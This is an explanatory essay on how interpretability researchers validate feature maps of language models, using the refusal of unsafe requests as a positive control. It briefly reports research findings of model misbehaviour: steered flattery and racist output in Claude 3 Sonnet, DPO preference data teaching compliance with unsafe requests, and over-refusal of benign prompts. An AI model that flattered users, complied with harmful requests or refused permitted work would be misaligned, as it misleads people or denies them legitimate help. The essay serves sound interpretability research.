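# Testing interpretability feature maps on known behavioural links in language models

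## Features, feature maps and behavioural links

A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Interpretability is the field of AI research that studies what happens inside such networks. One of its products is the feature map, a table or graph of scored links between properties that researchers have located inside a model, or between those properties and the model's behaviour. A map might, for instance, link prompts about speculative physics to flattering answers. Few people would have guessed that link, so readers have some reason to doubt it. One way to test the map is to check whether it also contains a different link that other evidence has already established. Experimental scientists call this a positive control, which means running a method on a case where the effect is known to be present to see whether the method detects it.

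The link between unsafe requests and refusals is a natural candidate for testing feature maps. Companies train chat models to refuse requests for help with crime or violence, and the models mostly do so. Researchers can establish the link by counting outputs, or by reading or changing the model's internal state.

### One link, three kinds of evidence

Counting a model's outputs requires no access to its internals. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the safety report for the model Claude Opus 4.1, gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% on requests that violate the company's rules and a refusal rate of 0.08% on benign requests. The second figure matters as much as the first because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the violating requests, even though its refusals would have no connection with safety. Anthropic later described the same pattern of high harmless response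 rates and little over-refusal for Claude Opus 5.

The link also depends on how the prompt ends. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that three openly available chat models refused 100%, 96% and 98% of harmful instructions when the prompt ended with the fixed template text that normally follows a user's instruction. Without that text, the rates dropped to 85.3%, 58.9% and 81.3%.

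To study the link between harmful requests and refusal inside the model, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, recorded the model's internal state just before the reply begins. For each internal feature, they computed how often it was active on harmful prompts that the model refused, and subtracted how often it was active on benign prompts that the model answered. A feature active on 90% of the first group and 5% of the second would score 0.85. Because the two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, a high-scoring feature could track either. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds that the model represents the two separately. Internal states at the end of the instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while states at the end of the template text cluster by whether the model refuses,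 and the two groupings do not always correlate strongly.

Changing a model's internal state can show that a feature influences behaviour, which counting alone cannot. If strengthening a feature produces more refusals, for example, the feature has some influence on refusing. How researchers change the state depends on what a feature is.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token by a long list of numbers called the activation. Each layer also contains neurons, units that output one number each. Most neurons don't stand for a single property of the text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected 50 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

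A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that researchers treat as standing for one property of the text. A direction is a particular pattern across many numbers. The usual explanation of how models represent these properties is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model has more properties to represent than numbers to represent them with, so it represents each property as a direction, and the directions overlap slightly. The hypothesis is popular and useful, but Templeton and colleagues describe it as not yet well tested.

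A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites each activation as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature $i$ is for an activation $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the feature directions $d_i$, each in proportion to its activity, plus a constant $b$:

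$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training pursues two aims that pull against each other. The rebuilt activation should be close to the original, and few features should be active. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of activity.

A toy case with three features and activations of two numbers shows how this works. "Physics" has the direction (1, 0), "cookery" (0, 1) and "law" (−0.6, −0.8). The first number rises with physics and the second with cookery, and both fall with law, so neither number represents just one property. The encoder uses these directions as its weights, with a bias of −0.5 for cookery and zero for the others, and $b$ is zero.

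For the activation (2, 0.3), the encoder computes 2 for physics, −0.2 for cookery and −1.44 for law, and ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. The decoder returns (2, 0), so the squared error is 0.09. Without the cookery bias, cookery would be active at 0.3 and the reconstruction would be exact. Which version has the lower loss depends on the penalty weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda$ = 0.5, the single-feature version has a loss of 0.09 + 1.0 = 1.09 and the exact version has a loss of 1.15, so training would favour dropping cookery. At $\lambda$ = 0.1, the losses are 0.29 and 0.23, so training would keep cookery. The dictionary's reconstruction can therefore omit a weak property that is present in the activation.

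Overlap causes another kind of error. If physics and law both occur at strength 2, the activation is (0.8, −1.6) and the encoder computes 0.8 for each, less than half the true strength. The scheme depends on few features being active at once.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

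### Labels, steering and ablation

Training an SAE produces numbered features without names. To label a feature, researchers collect texts on which it is strongly active, show them to another language model and ask what they have in common. The answer, perhaps "references to the Golden Gate Bridge", becomes the label. The label is a guess from examples, and if it is wrong, researchers can misdescribe a real behavioural link.

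Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activation as the model runs, or amplifying the feature, to see how the output changes. Ablation means removing a feature or component to see what the model no longer does. In the toy case, steering the activation (2, 0.3) towards physics by 3 units gives (5, 0.3), and ablating physics gives (0, 0.3). Templeton and colleagues steered with a feature for sycophantic praise. Claude 3 Sonnet ordinarily pointed out that "Stop and smell the roses" is an old saying when a user presented it as new. It called the user an unmatched genius when the feature was held at five times its maximum activity.

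That is good evidence that the feature can produce flattery, but weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, in which the feature never gets near five times its maximum. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for hatred and slurs at twenty times its maximum, the model wrote racist text, and they similarly caution that this does not mean it would do so in normal operation.

In the refusal experiments, Joad and colleagues computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal, from declining to help with a crime to asking for missing information. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and benign prompts. A successful steering test on one of these directions would therefore not show that it was the right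 one. Ablation distinguished between the directions better. Removing the direction for safety refusals sharply reduced refusals of that kind, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the time when a request was incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities.

### Behavioural links and maps of them

A behavioural link is a regularity such that when the input has property A, the output tends to have property B. "Tends" implies a comparison with inputs that lack A. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), which studies what a model will learn from a training dataset, shows why a link must specify both A and B. Suppose an analysis finds that refusals are common among the responses the dataset favours. The model might be learning to refuse unsafe requests, which is a safeguard, or to refuse harmless requests for advice, which is a fault. A link must specify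 the kind of prompt to distinguish these two cases.

A feature map collects many such links, using features or clusters of features to represent A and B. It gives each link a score, usually for how much B changes when A is present. Each entry therefore describes behaviour only indirectly, and it can be wrong because the features do not track A and B, the labels misdescribe the features, or the score reflects something other than a link.

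"Feature map" can also mean a picture of which features resemble each other. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) presents a "global feature map" of 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs. The map was made with UMAP, a technique that reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep similar items close together. Programming features fill a large region of it. The map is useful for seeing what the dictionary contains, but nearness on it indicates resemblance. A feature for requests about poisons might be next to one for murder mysteries and far from any feature for refusals, even if the poison feature reliably leads to a refusal feature.

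Bhalla and colleagues show two panels and a ranked list on one screen. The panels, which they call feature maps, show features clustered by similarity. The list ranks pairs of prompt cluster and response cluster by the strength of their association, and it is the only one of the three that maps links. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, introduced attribution graphs, which are also maps of links. They trace the steps of a computation on chosen prompts, inside a more interpretable replacement model that approximates the original. An attribution graph can trace one refusal in detail without establishing that the same route operates on other prompts.

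### Fine-tuning and preference data

Models learn behavioural links during training. Developers first train the model to predict a very large amount of text. They then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with example responses to raise the probability of those responses. If the example responses are refusals of unsafe requests, the model learns to refuse such requests.

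Preference training instead uses comparisons, each made up of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. An older procedure first trains a separate reward model to score responses as people would. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

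The shortcut comes from a piece of algebra, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. For any reward $r$, the best model under the drift penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives to a response, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ belongs to the reference copy, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly:

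$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so the term in brackets is zero and the loss is 0.693. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626 if training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one.

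This formula does not include the reason one response was better, so if the chosen responses are more accurate and also contain more bold type, DPO can teach the model both. DPO can also weaken a link that earlier training created. Bhalla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, an open dataset, and found that its safety score was lower after DPO than after SFT alone. Some of the preference pairs favoured compliance with unsafe requests. A researcher who wants to use refusal as a known link therefore has to confirm that it exists in the same version of the model that the map describes.

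### No complete list of links

Ideally, one would check a feature map against a complete list of the model's behavioural links. Nobody has that list for a naturally trained model. The developers know what data they used, but, as the preference pairs show, the data do not include an explicit statement of what they teach the model. Testing outputs can confirm only the links that somebody has thought to test.

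The list can't come from the features either. Templeton and colleagues write that it is unclear what the "ground truth" objective for an SAE is, since reconstruction and sparsity are only proxies for interpretability. They think their dictionaries probably contain orders of magnitude fewer features than the full set, and they have no estimate of the total. Even the smallest of their three dictionaries has about a million features, which makes around a trillion ordered pairs, too many to check by experiment.

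When a map contains a link that nobody has tested, the link could be a discovery or an artefact of the method, and researchers cannot tell which from the map alone. When a map omits a real link, there may be no sign of the omission. Researchers can still test the map on the few links whose presence or absence they have established by other means.

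## How a feature map is built and what its links claim

Whether a known link is a fair test of a map depends on what the map measures. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla and colleagues built the maps by measuring how the chosen responses in a preference dataset differ from the rejected ones, and how that difference varies across the dataset. They did not sample a model's replies or trace what caused them. Each link is a hypothesis about what a model will learn if developers train it on those preferences.

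The dataset is Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses that the research institute Ai2 (2026) made and published in full. Bhalla and colleagues ran the text through a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that had gone through SFT but not DPO, and described its activations with an SAE of about 65,000 features. The SAE explains 83% of the variance on Dolci's preference data, so a property that exists only in the other 17% can't appear on a map. The paper gives the SAE's layer as 24 in the main text and 20 in the appendix, and the training texts also differ between the two, so the maps may come from more than one SAE.

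### From prompts to responses

The prompt-conditioned pipeline starts with a kind of prompt and looks for what is unusual about the chosen responses to it. An SAE produces a value for every feature on every token, so the pipeline first reduces each text to one number per feature, usually the feature's highest activity anywhere in the text. The prompt matrix $P$ holds these maxima for the prompts, with a row for each example and a column for each feature. The response-delta matrix $D$ holds the chosen response's maximum minus the rejected response's:

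$$D_{i,f} = \max_{t \in \mathrm{chosen}_i} a_{i,t,f} \; - \max_{t \in \mathrm{rejected}_i} a_{i,t,f}$$

Here $a_{i,t,f}$ is the activity of feature $f$ on token $t$ of example $i$. If a flattery feature peaks at 5 in the chosen response and at 1 in the rejected one, its entry in $D$ is 4. The pipeline can also use the share of tokens on which a feature is active. A feature active on 6 of 200 chosen tokens and 1 of 100 rejected tokens then has an entry of 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. The maximum reflects a single strong compliment, while the share better reflects a tone that runs through the whole response.

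With 65,000 features on each side, there are more than 4 billion possible links. SAEs also tend to split one behaviour into many narrow features. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group the features into clusters. They first drop features that are active in fewer than 200 examples, along with response features that hardly differ between chosen and rejected responses. They then describe each remaining feature with 128 numbers by applying singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns of joint variation in a table, to a sample of 30,000 examples. The k-means algorithm then puts features with similar numbers in the same cluster.

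Features in a prompt cluster tend to be active on the same prompts, while those in a response cluster tend to shift together between rejected and chosen responses. Neither rule requires the features to have similar meanings. For example, if the chosen responses often add compliments and bullet points together, features for both could end up in one response cluster, and someone labelling it might notice only the compliments.

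The pipeline then scores each example for each prompt cluster, using either the fraction of the cluster's features that are active on the prompt or their average activity. For each cluster, it selects the highest-scoring examples, up to a fixed number. This selection uses only the prompt, which both responses share, so it cannot simply pick out the examples in which the more flattering response won.

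Finally, the pipeline computes a score, $u$, for how far each example shifts along a response cluster. It standardises the example's entry in $D$ for each feature in the cluster, by subtracting the mean of that feature's entries across the dataset and dividing by their standard deviation, and then averages the results. A link's score is the average of $u$ over the selected examples minus its average over all the others.

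### A worked link

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, and the pipeline selects the 50 whose prompts most strongly express speculative physics. The average shift towards flattery is 0.8 standard deviations in the selected examples and 0.1 in the other 950. The dataset mean is therefore (50 × 0.8 + 950 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.135. Subtracting it gives averages of 0.665 and −0.035, which still differ by 0.7.

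Bhalla and colleagues report two further statistics. Cohen's $d$ divides the difference by the typical spread of scores within the groups, and the two-sample statistic $z$ divides it by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from sample to sample:

$$d = \frac{\Delta}{s_{\mathrm{pooled}}} \qquad\qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{s_{\mathrm{in}}^2 / n_{\mathrm{in}} + s_{\mathrm{out}}^2 / n_{\mathrm{out}}}}$$

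For simplicity, we take the standard deviation as 1 in both groups, though it would usually be smaller because the score averages several features that aren't perfectly correlated. Then $d$ is 0.7, a medium to large effect by the usual rule of thumb. The standard error is $\sqrt{1/50 + 1/950}$ = 0.145, so $z$ is about 4.8.

For a given difference, $z$ grows with the size of the dataset, while $d$ does not. With 500 selected examples and 9,500 others, a difference of only 0.22 would also give a $z$ of 4.8, but $d$ would be 0.22, a small effect. A map ranked by $z$ will therefore favour common kinds of prompt, even when the preferences on those prompts hardly differ from those in the rest of the data.

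A positive link means that the chosen responses lean further towards flattery on physics prompts than on other prompts, but they may not lean towards flattery in either group. Suppose the average shifts had been −0.1 for physics prompts and −0.8 for the others. The rejected responses would then be the more flattering ones in both groups. Subtracting the dataset mean of −0.765 would still give 0.665 and −0.035, as before, so the pipeline would report the same difference, $d$ and $z$. A user has to look at the raw shifts or read the examples to learn whether the chosen responses lean towards flattery at all.

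Comparing each group with the rest of the data, by subtracting the average of the other examples, removes any tendency that is equally strong throughout the data. For example, if the chosen responses are generally longer, many features have more chances to fire on them, and a comparison with zero would link almost every kind of prompt to almost every feature.

### From responses back to the data

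The feature-conditioned pipeline works in the opposite direction, starting with a concept that appears in responses, such as refusal, and searching for the parts of the dataset whose preferences favour or disfavour it.

Bhalla and colleagues formed their feature clusters before analysing any preferences. They used the SAE's training text to measure how much knowing whether one feature fired reveals about whether another did. They then connected the 1% of feature pairs with the strongest relationship and ran an algorithm that finds densely connected groups. Dropping groups of fewer than four features left 814 clusters.

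The pipeline next sorts the preference pairs into data clusters by what their responses are about. For each feature in a cluster, it adds the share of chosen tokens on which the feature fires to the share of rejected tokens on which it fires:

$$s_{i,m} = \sum_{g} (c_{i,g} + r_{i,g})$$

Swapping the chosen and rejected responses does not change this sum. The pipeline sets aside the 5% of pairs with the least activity and groups the remaining 246,849 into 512 data clusters with a median size of 401.

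The pipeline calculates a signed score only at this point. Each feature gets +1 if it fires on more than 1% of tokens only in the chosen response, −1 if it does so only in the rejected response, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average of these values over the feature cluster. If 4 of 10 refusal features pass the threshold in the chosen response and 1 passes it in the rejected response, the score is 0.3. The pipeline then compares the average score inside each data cluster with the average outside it, using the same three statistics as before.

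The data clusters must not come from the signed score, because the test would then be circular. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the refusal or the story became the chosen response in each of 1,000 preference pairs about violent fiction. The signed score would be +1 in about half of the pairs and −1 in the rest. Clustering on that score would separate the +1 pairs from the −1 pairs, so the two groups would differ by 2, the largest possible difference, although the data contain no preference. Clustering on the sum $s$ instead would probably put all 1,000 pairs in the same cluster, because their sums are similar, and the average signed score in that cluster would be close to zero. An average far from zero would probably be due to the preferences themselves.

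Crossing 512 data clusters with 814 feature clusters gives 416,768 possible links. If every score were normally distributed noise, the expected number of links reaching a $z$ of 4.8 in either direction would be about 0.7. The number of chance links could be higher, because the test treats examples as independent when many share a source or template. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the paper, tells users of its online viewer to use $z$ for ranking and not as a literal p-value, because the pairs are coupled by construction.

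To remove unstable links, the pipeline splits the examples into even-numbered and odd-numbered rows and recalculates the difference in each half. A link passes if both differences have the same sign, which some links will do by chance. The default ranking then uses the smaller difference, so a link with differences of 0.30 and 0.05 ranks below one with 0.15 and 0.14, even though the first link has the higher average. The viewer also requires at least 10 features in the feature cluster and at least 25 examples in the data cluster.

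A split like this guards against effects that come from a few odd examples, but it is weaker against faults that both halves share. The two halves use the same data clusters, and near-identical examples can end up in both, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a replication on new data. Bhalla and colleagues describe the filter only for the feature-conditioned pipeline, so a high-ranking link from prompts to responses may not have passed such a filter.

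### Four things a link can mean

The link "speculative physics leads to flattery" could describe a dataset, a model's internal states or its replies. The table lists four versions of the link and the evidence each one needs.

| Kind of claim | What it means for physics and flattery | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Association in a dataset | Chosen responses lean further towards flattery when the prompt is about speculative physics | Scores or counts across the dataset |
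| Representation in the model | The model has features that track speculative physics and flattery | Feature activity on texts with and without each property |
| Cause inside the model | Activity in the physics feature raises activity in the flattery feature | Changes to the physics feature while the model runs |
| Behaviour in outputs | The model flatters users more when they ask about speculative physics | A comparison of its replies to different prompts |

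Both of Bhalla and colleagues' pipelines directly measure associations in a dataset, and such associations can have mundane explanations. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for features that occur in the same documents more often than chance would predict. In the Pile, a large collection of training text, features for questions and answers often appeared with features for software. When the researchers read the documents, they found discussions in the style of StackExchange, a question-and-answer site popular with programmers, so the association was real but came from where the text was collected.

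When two prompt properties often occur together, the associations of one can also show up for the other. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar map from prompt features to differences between chosen and rejected responses, and proves under simplifying assumptions that its rows mix when prompt features are active together. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prompts concern speculative physics and that in 180 the user presents an idea of their own, with 80 prompts in both groups. The preferences favour flattery by 0.5 when users present their own idea and by 0 otherwise, whatever the topic. Physics prompts then average 0.5 × 80/100 = 0.4, against about 0.06 for the others, so a map would link physics to flattery with a difference of 0.34.

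The theorem also shows how to separate the two properties by multiplying the map by the inverse of the table of how often each pair of prompt features is active together. In the example, this gives 0 for physics and 0.5 for presenting an idea. The correction works only if the dictionary has a feature for presenting an idea and the effects of different prompt features are additive. DSPA uses the uncorrected map, and Bhalla and colleagues' comparison with the remaining examples doesn't remove this kind of mixing either.

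### Whose features are they?

An association found using one model's features doesn't show that the model that wrote the text has those features. Jiang and colleagues passed text written by Grok-4 and other models through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and analysed it with the reader's SAE. They note that this interprets the data, not the model that wrote it. If the reader's feature for clarifying ambiguities is often active on Grok-4's replies, the replies probably do clarify ambiguities, but Grok-4 could represent that property quite differently.

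Bhalla and colleagues have better grounds for a claim about representation, because the model that reads the data is the same one they later train with DPO. They measure which features are active while the model reads responses that other systems wrote. From these features they predict whether training on the responses will change what the model writes, and they tested that prediction separately by training the model. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plain-language account of the work, therefore overstates the method when it argues that they can measure what a model will learn, where another language model reading the dataset would have to guess.

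To represent a property, a feature must also track that property and little else. A feature active on physics prompts might be responding to equations, or to long messages from enthusiastic amateurs. Comparing its activity on closely matched texts, such as speculative and orthodox physics questions of the same length, would help distinguish these possibilities. Even two accurate features could be active in the same conversation without either affecting the other.

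### Causal graphs of features

To claim that one feature causes another, researchers have to change something inside the model or estimate the effect of doing so. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built an influential early causal map for Pythia-70M, a small language model. They started with a behaviour and searched for the features that produce it, whereas Bhalla and colleagues search a dataset for links that nobody specified.

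One behaviour was matching a verb to its subject. The researchers used pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". They then ran the model on "The teacher" but gave one feature the value it has for "The teachers". The resulting change in the measure is the feature's indirect effect. If the swap raised the probability of "are" from 3% to 15% and lowered that of "is" from 60% to 30%, the measure would rise from −3.0 to −0.7, an indirect effect of 2.3.

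Running the model separately for every feature would take too long. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each feature by the slope of the measure at the feature's original value. This fails when the slope changes between the feature's original and new values. Suppose a feature has no effect until its activity passes 1, after which each further unit adds 1 to the measure. Raising its activity from 0 to 2 adds 1, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching underestimated effects in the earliest parts of the model. They used a slower method that averages the slope at ten points between the two values, which gives the correct answer of 1 in this example.

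They kept the features whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold, and used a similar approximation to find the connections between them. The graph also has nodes for the SAEs' errors, the parts of the activations that the SAEs fail to reconstruct. Without these nodes, the graph would leave out any cause that the SAEs had missed. Removing the errors in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, severely disrupted the model.

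To check a graph, Marks and colleagues kept its nodes intact, set everything else to its average value, and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average of the measure with only the graph's nodes intact ($C$), no nodes intact ($\varnothing$) or the full model intact ($M$). A score of 1 means that the graph accounts for all of the performance. Across four kinds of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes generally accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that graphs made from neurons can perform as well as SAE graphs of the same size.

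One graph covered sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" rather than the nearer "managers". Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular, some detect the start of the clause about the managers, and others favour a singular or plural verb. The researchers used a high threshold to keep the labelling manageable, which left 86 nodes. The graph's faithfulness was 0.21, so it is easy to follow but accounts for only about a fifth of the model's performance.

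The choice of threshold matters even more in larger models. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which repeats the method with Gemma-2-2B, between about 10,700 and 31,100 features per example have nonzero attribution scores, so any graph that a person can read leaves out nearly all of them.

### How researchers trace circuits now

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers built such graphs with transcoders instead of SAEs. An SAE rebuilds an activation, while a transcoder predicts the output of an MLP, the part of a layer that contains its neurons, from that MLP's input. Because the transcoder imitates a step of the computation, researchers can put it in the MLP's place and follow the computation through its features.

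For a single prompt, they run this replacement model while holding fixed the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and the factors that rescale activations. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the source feature's activity multiplied by the match between the direction the source adds to the activation and the direction the target responds to. If the source has an activity of 2 and adds (0.5, 0.5) per unit, and the target responds to (1, 0), the match is 0.5 and the source contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the target's input.

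*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that these effects are exact only if attention and rescaling stay unchanged. Suppose a physics feature leads to flattery by making later tokens attend to the user's claim of a breakthrough. The graph would show information passing from that claim to the reply, but not the physics feature's role in directing attention there.

The resulting attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidate next tokens. Researchers discard weak connections and interpret the rest, often by hand. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping related features automatically to reduce this work. The open library *circuit-tracer*, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski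 developed as fellows at Anthropic, computes graphs and lets users change feature values to check whether the output changes as the graph implies.

A standard example uses a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes active features for capitals and states, followed by a feature for Texas, which raises the probability of "Austin". This attribution graph, like any other, supports a causal claim only about its own prompt.

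The same features can appear in both kinds of map with different links between them. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds one graph of concepts that occur together across a collection of texts, and another of concepts that appear to support each other as the model processes a chosen passage. Two concepts might often occur together because textbooks discuss them in the same chapter, but have no link in the second graph.

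### From mechanisms to behaviour

Some studies use a map of associations to choose what to change inside a model. As the model writes, DSPA, for example, looks up the prompt's features in the map and weakens the response features that the map associates with rejected responses. This raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 3.91 to 4.39 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with answers judged by GPT-4o. Weakening the same fixed set of features for every prompt lowered the score to 3.49, so matching the features to the prompt helped. On AlpacaEval, which also uses an automated judge, DSPA lowered the larger Gemma-2-9B's score from 21.12 to 20.00.

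These scores are evidence that the map contains useful information about what to change, but they provide little support for any single link, because DSPA uses many links at once. Wedgwood and colleagues also intervened only on the response features. To test whether a physics feature causes a flattery feature to activate, they would have had to change the physics feature and measure the flattery feature.

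Even a well-tested causal link may not change the model's behaviour in a way users would notice. The verb experiments measure the probability of one word, whereas flattery develops over a whole reply, and another part of the model might counteract the flattery feature before it affects the text. To test the behaviour directly, researchers can collect replies to speculative physics prompts and to similar prompts on other subjects, then have judges who don't know the hypothesis rate the flattery. If the link is a prediction about training, they also need replies from before and after the training. Bhalla and colleagues checked several of their predictions this way.

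A known link can therefore be a poor test of a map because it is a different kind of link from those on the map. Suppose someone tests a map of Dolci by checking whether it links unsafe requests to refusals, because the SFT model reliably refuses such requests. The map describes preferences in the data, not the model's behaviour, and some of Dolci's preference pairs favour complying with unsafe requests. An accurate map could lack the link, or show it with a negative sign, and would wrongly fail the test. A fairer test would use a preference that people had found by reading the pairs, or one that researchers had deliberately added to the data.

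## What a positive control tests and what makes one convincing

The idea of testing a method on a case with a known answer comes from laboratory practice. Hospitals, for example, screen patients for MRSA, a form of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists the antibiotic methicillin. *Evaluation of BacLite Rapid MRSA* assessed a rapid screening test and included a known MRSA strain in every run as a positive control. If the test gave the wrong result for that strain, the run was invalid.

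The rule makes sense because a patient's negative result could mean either that the patient doesn't carry MRSA or that the test isn't working. If the test misses the known strain, nobody can tell which is true. Detecting the strain shows only that the test can detect that strain, in that quantity and under those conditions, so it might still miss an infection with fewer bacteria. The control also gives no reason to trust positive results, since a test that always came out positive would pass.

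The same logic applies to feature maps, although interpretability researchers more often use the terms "validation" or "sanity checks". A map that shows no link between medical questions and flattery is evidence against the link only if the method would have found the link if it existed.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a positive control that failed. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the direction for refusal in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a chat model, lies within a group of directions for moral content, by measuring how far it overlaps with the group on a scale from 0 to 1. The control was a set of moral directions left out of the group, which should have scored high. Measured just before the model's reply, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while 5% of comparable random directions scored above 0.557. Because the measure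 failed to pick out moral directions, a low score for refusal could not be evidence that refusal is separate from morality.

The same control worked normally on the tokens of the user's request. The problem arose only at the position just before the reply, where activations vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, so random directions overlap considerably by chance. A control run only on the request would have given false confidence in the measurement made just before the reply. Researchers should therefore run a control on the same model, layer and dataset as the links they want to assess. *Uncontrolled pain*, a paper on the design of pain studies, similarly warns that controls borrowed from earlier studies are prone to bias.

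### How a positive control differs from other checks

A negative control is a case in which the effect is known to be absent. The MRSA researchers used a strain that methicillin can kill, from the same species. A map that linked every kind of prompt to every kind of response would pass the positive controls, because it would recover all the known links, but it would fail the negative controls.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing methods. Some of its tasks may be positive controls, but the best method might still recover only 40% of the known links. A good score on one model also doesn't show that the method worked when someone later applied it to another.

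If a pipeline has a systematic fault, even a careful replication with the same pipeline will reproduce it. Studies that use different methods can also disagree without showing which is right. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about one mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made the results incomparable. A case with a known answer would have let researchers check both methods.

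People choose a demonstration after they have seen the results. Bhalla and colleagues, for instance, illustrate their maps with some of the most interesting links they found, including the one between speculative physics and flattery. They tested these links by training a model, which provides evidence about the links they chose but can't provide a recovery rate, because a known link that the map missed would not have been among those they could choose. Lan and colleagues warn against relying on hand-picked examples and recommend testing random or full slices of the data and reporting the failures.

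### Six conditions

A positive control for a feature map is more convincing if it meets six conditions:

1. Evidence other than the map establishes the link.
2. Nobody used the link to tune the method.
3. The link is as rare, weak and abstract as the links that the map is meant to find.
4. The researchers run the whole pipeline, including the labels.
5. They fix the pass mark before they see the result.
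6. They run a simpler method alongside, such as reading the text or counting words.

### Independent evidence and tuning

Evidence for a known link should come from outside the map, preferably from a method that doesn't share the same weaknesses. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tests its methodology on the language model GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had worked out how this model identifies the recipient in a sentence about giving. The paper treats that mechanism as the known truth for a stage that uses activation patching, which swaps in internal values from another run of the model. But Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, point out that the earlier researchers had also used activation patching. If patching gives systematically misleading results, the two analyses could agree and both be wrong. Counting outputs, reading the training data or planting the link would give more independent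 evidence.

A known link stops being a fair test of a method if researchers tune the method to recover it. Bhalla and colleagues' pipelines involve many choices, such as how many clusters to form and how active a feature must be to count. Five choices with four options each would give 1,024 versions of a map. If researchers try several versions and keep the one that shows refusals most clearly, recovering the refusal link no longer tests the method.

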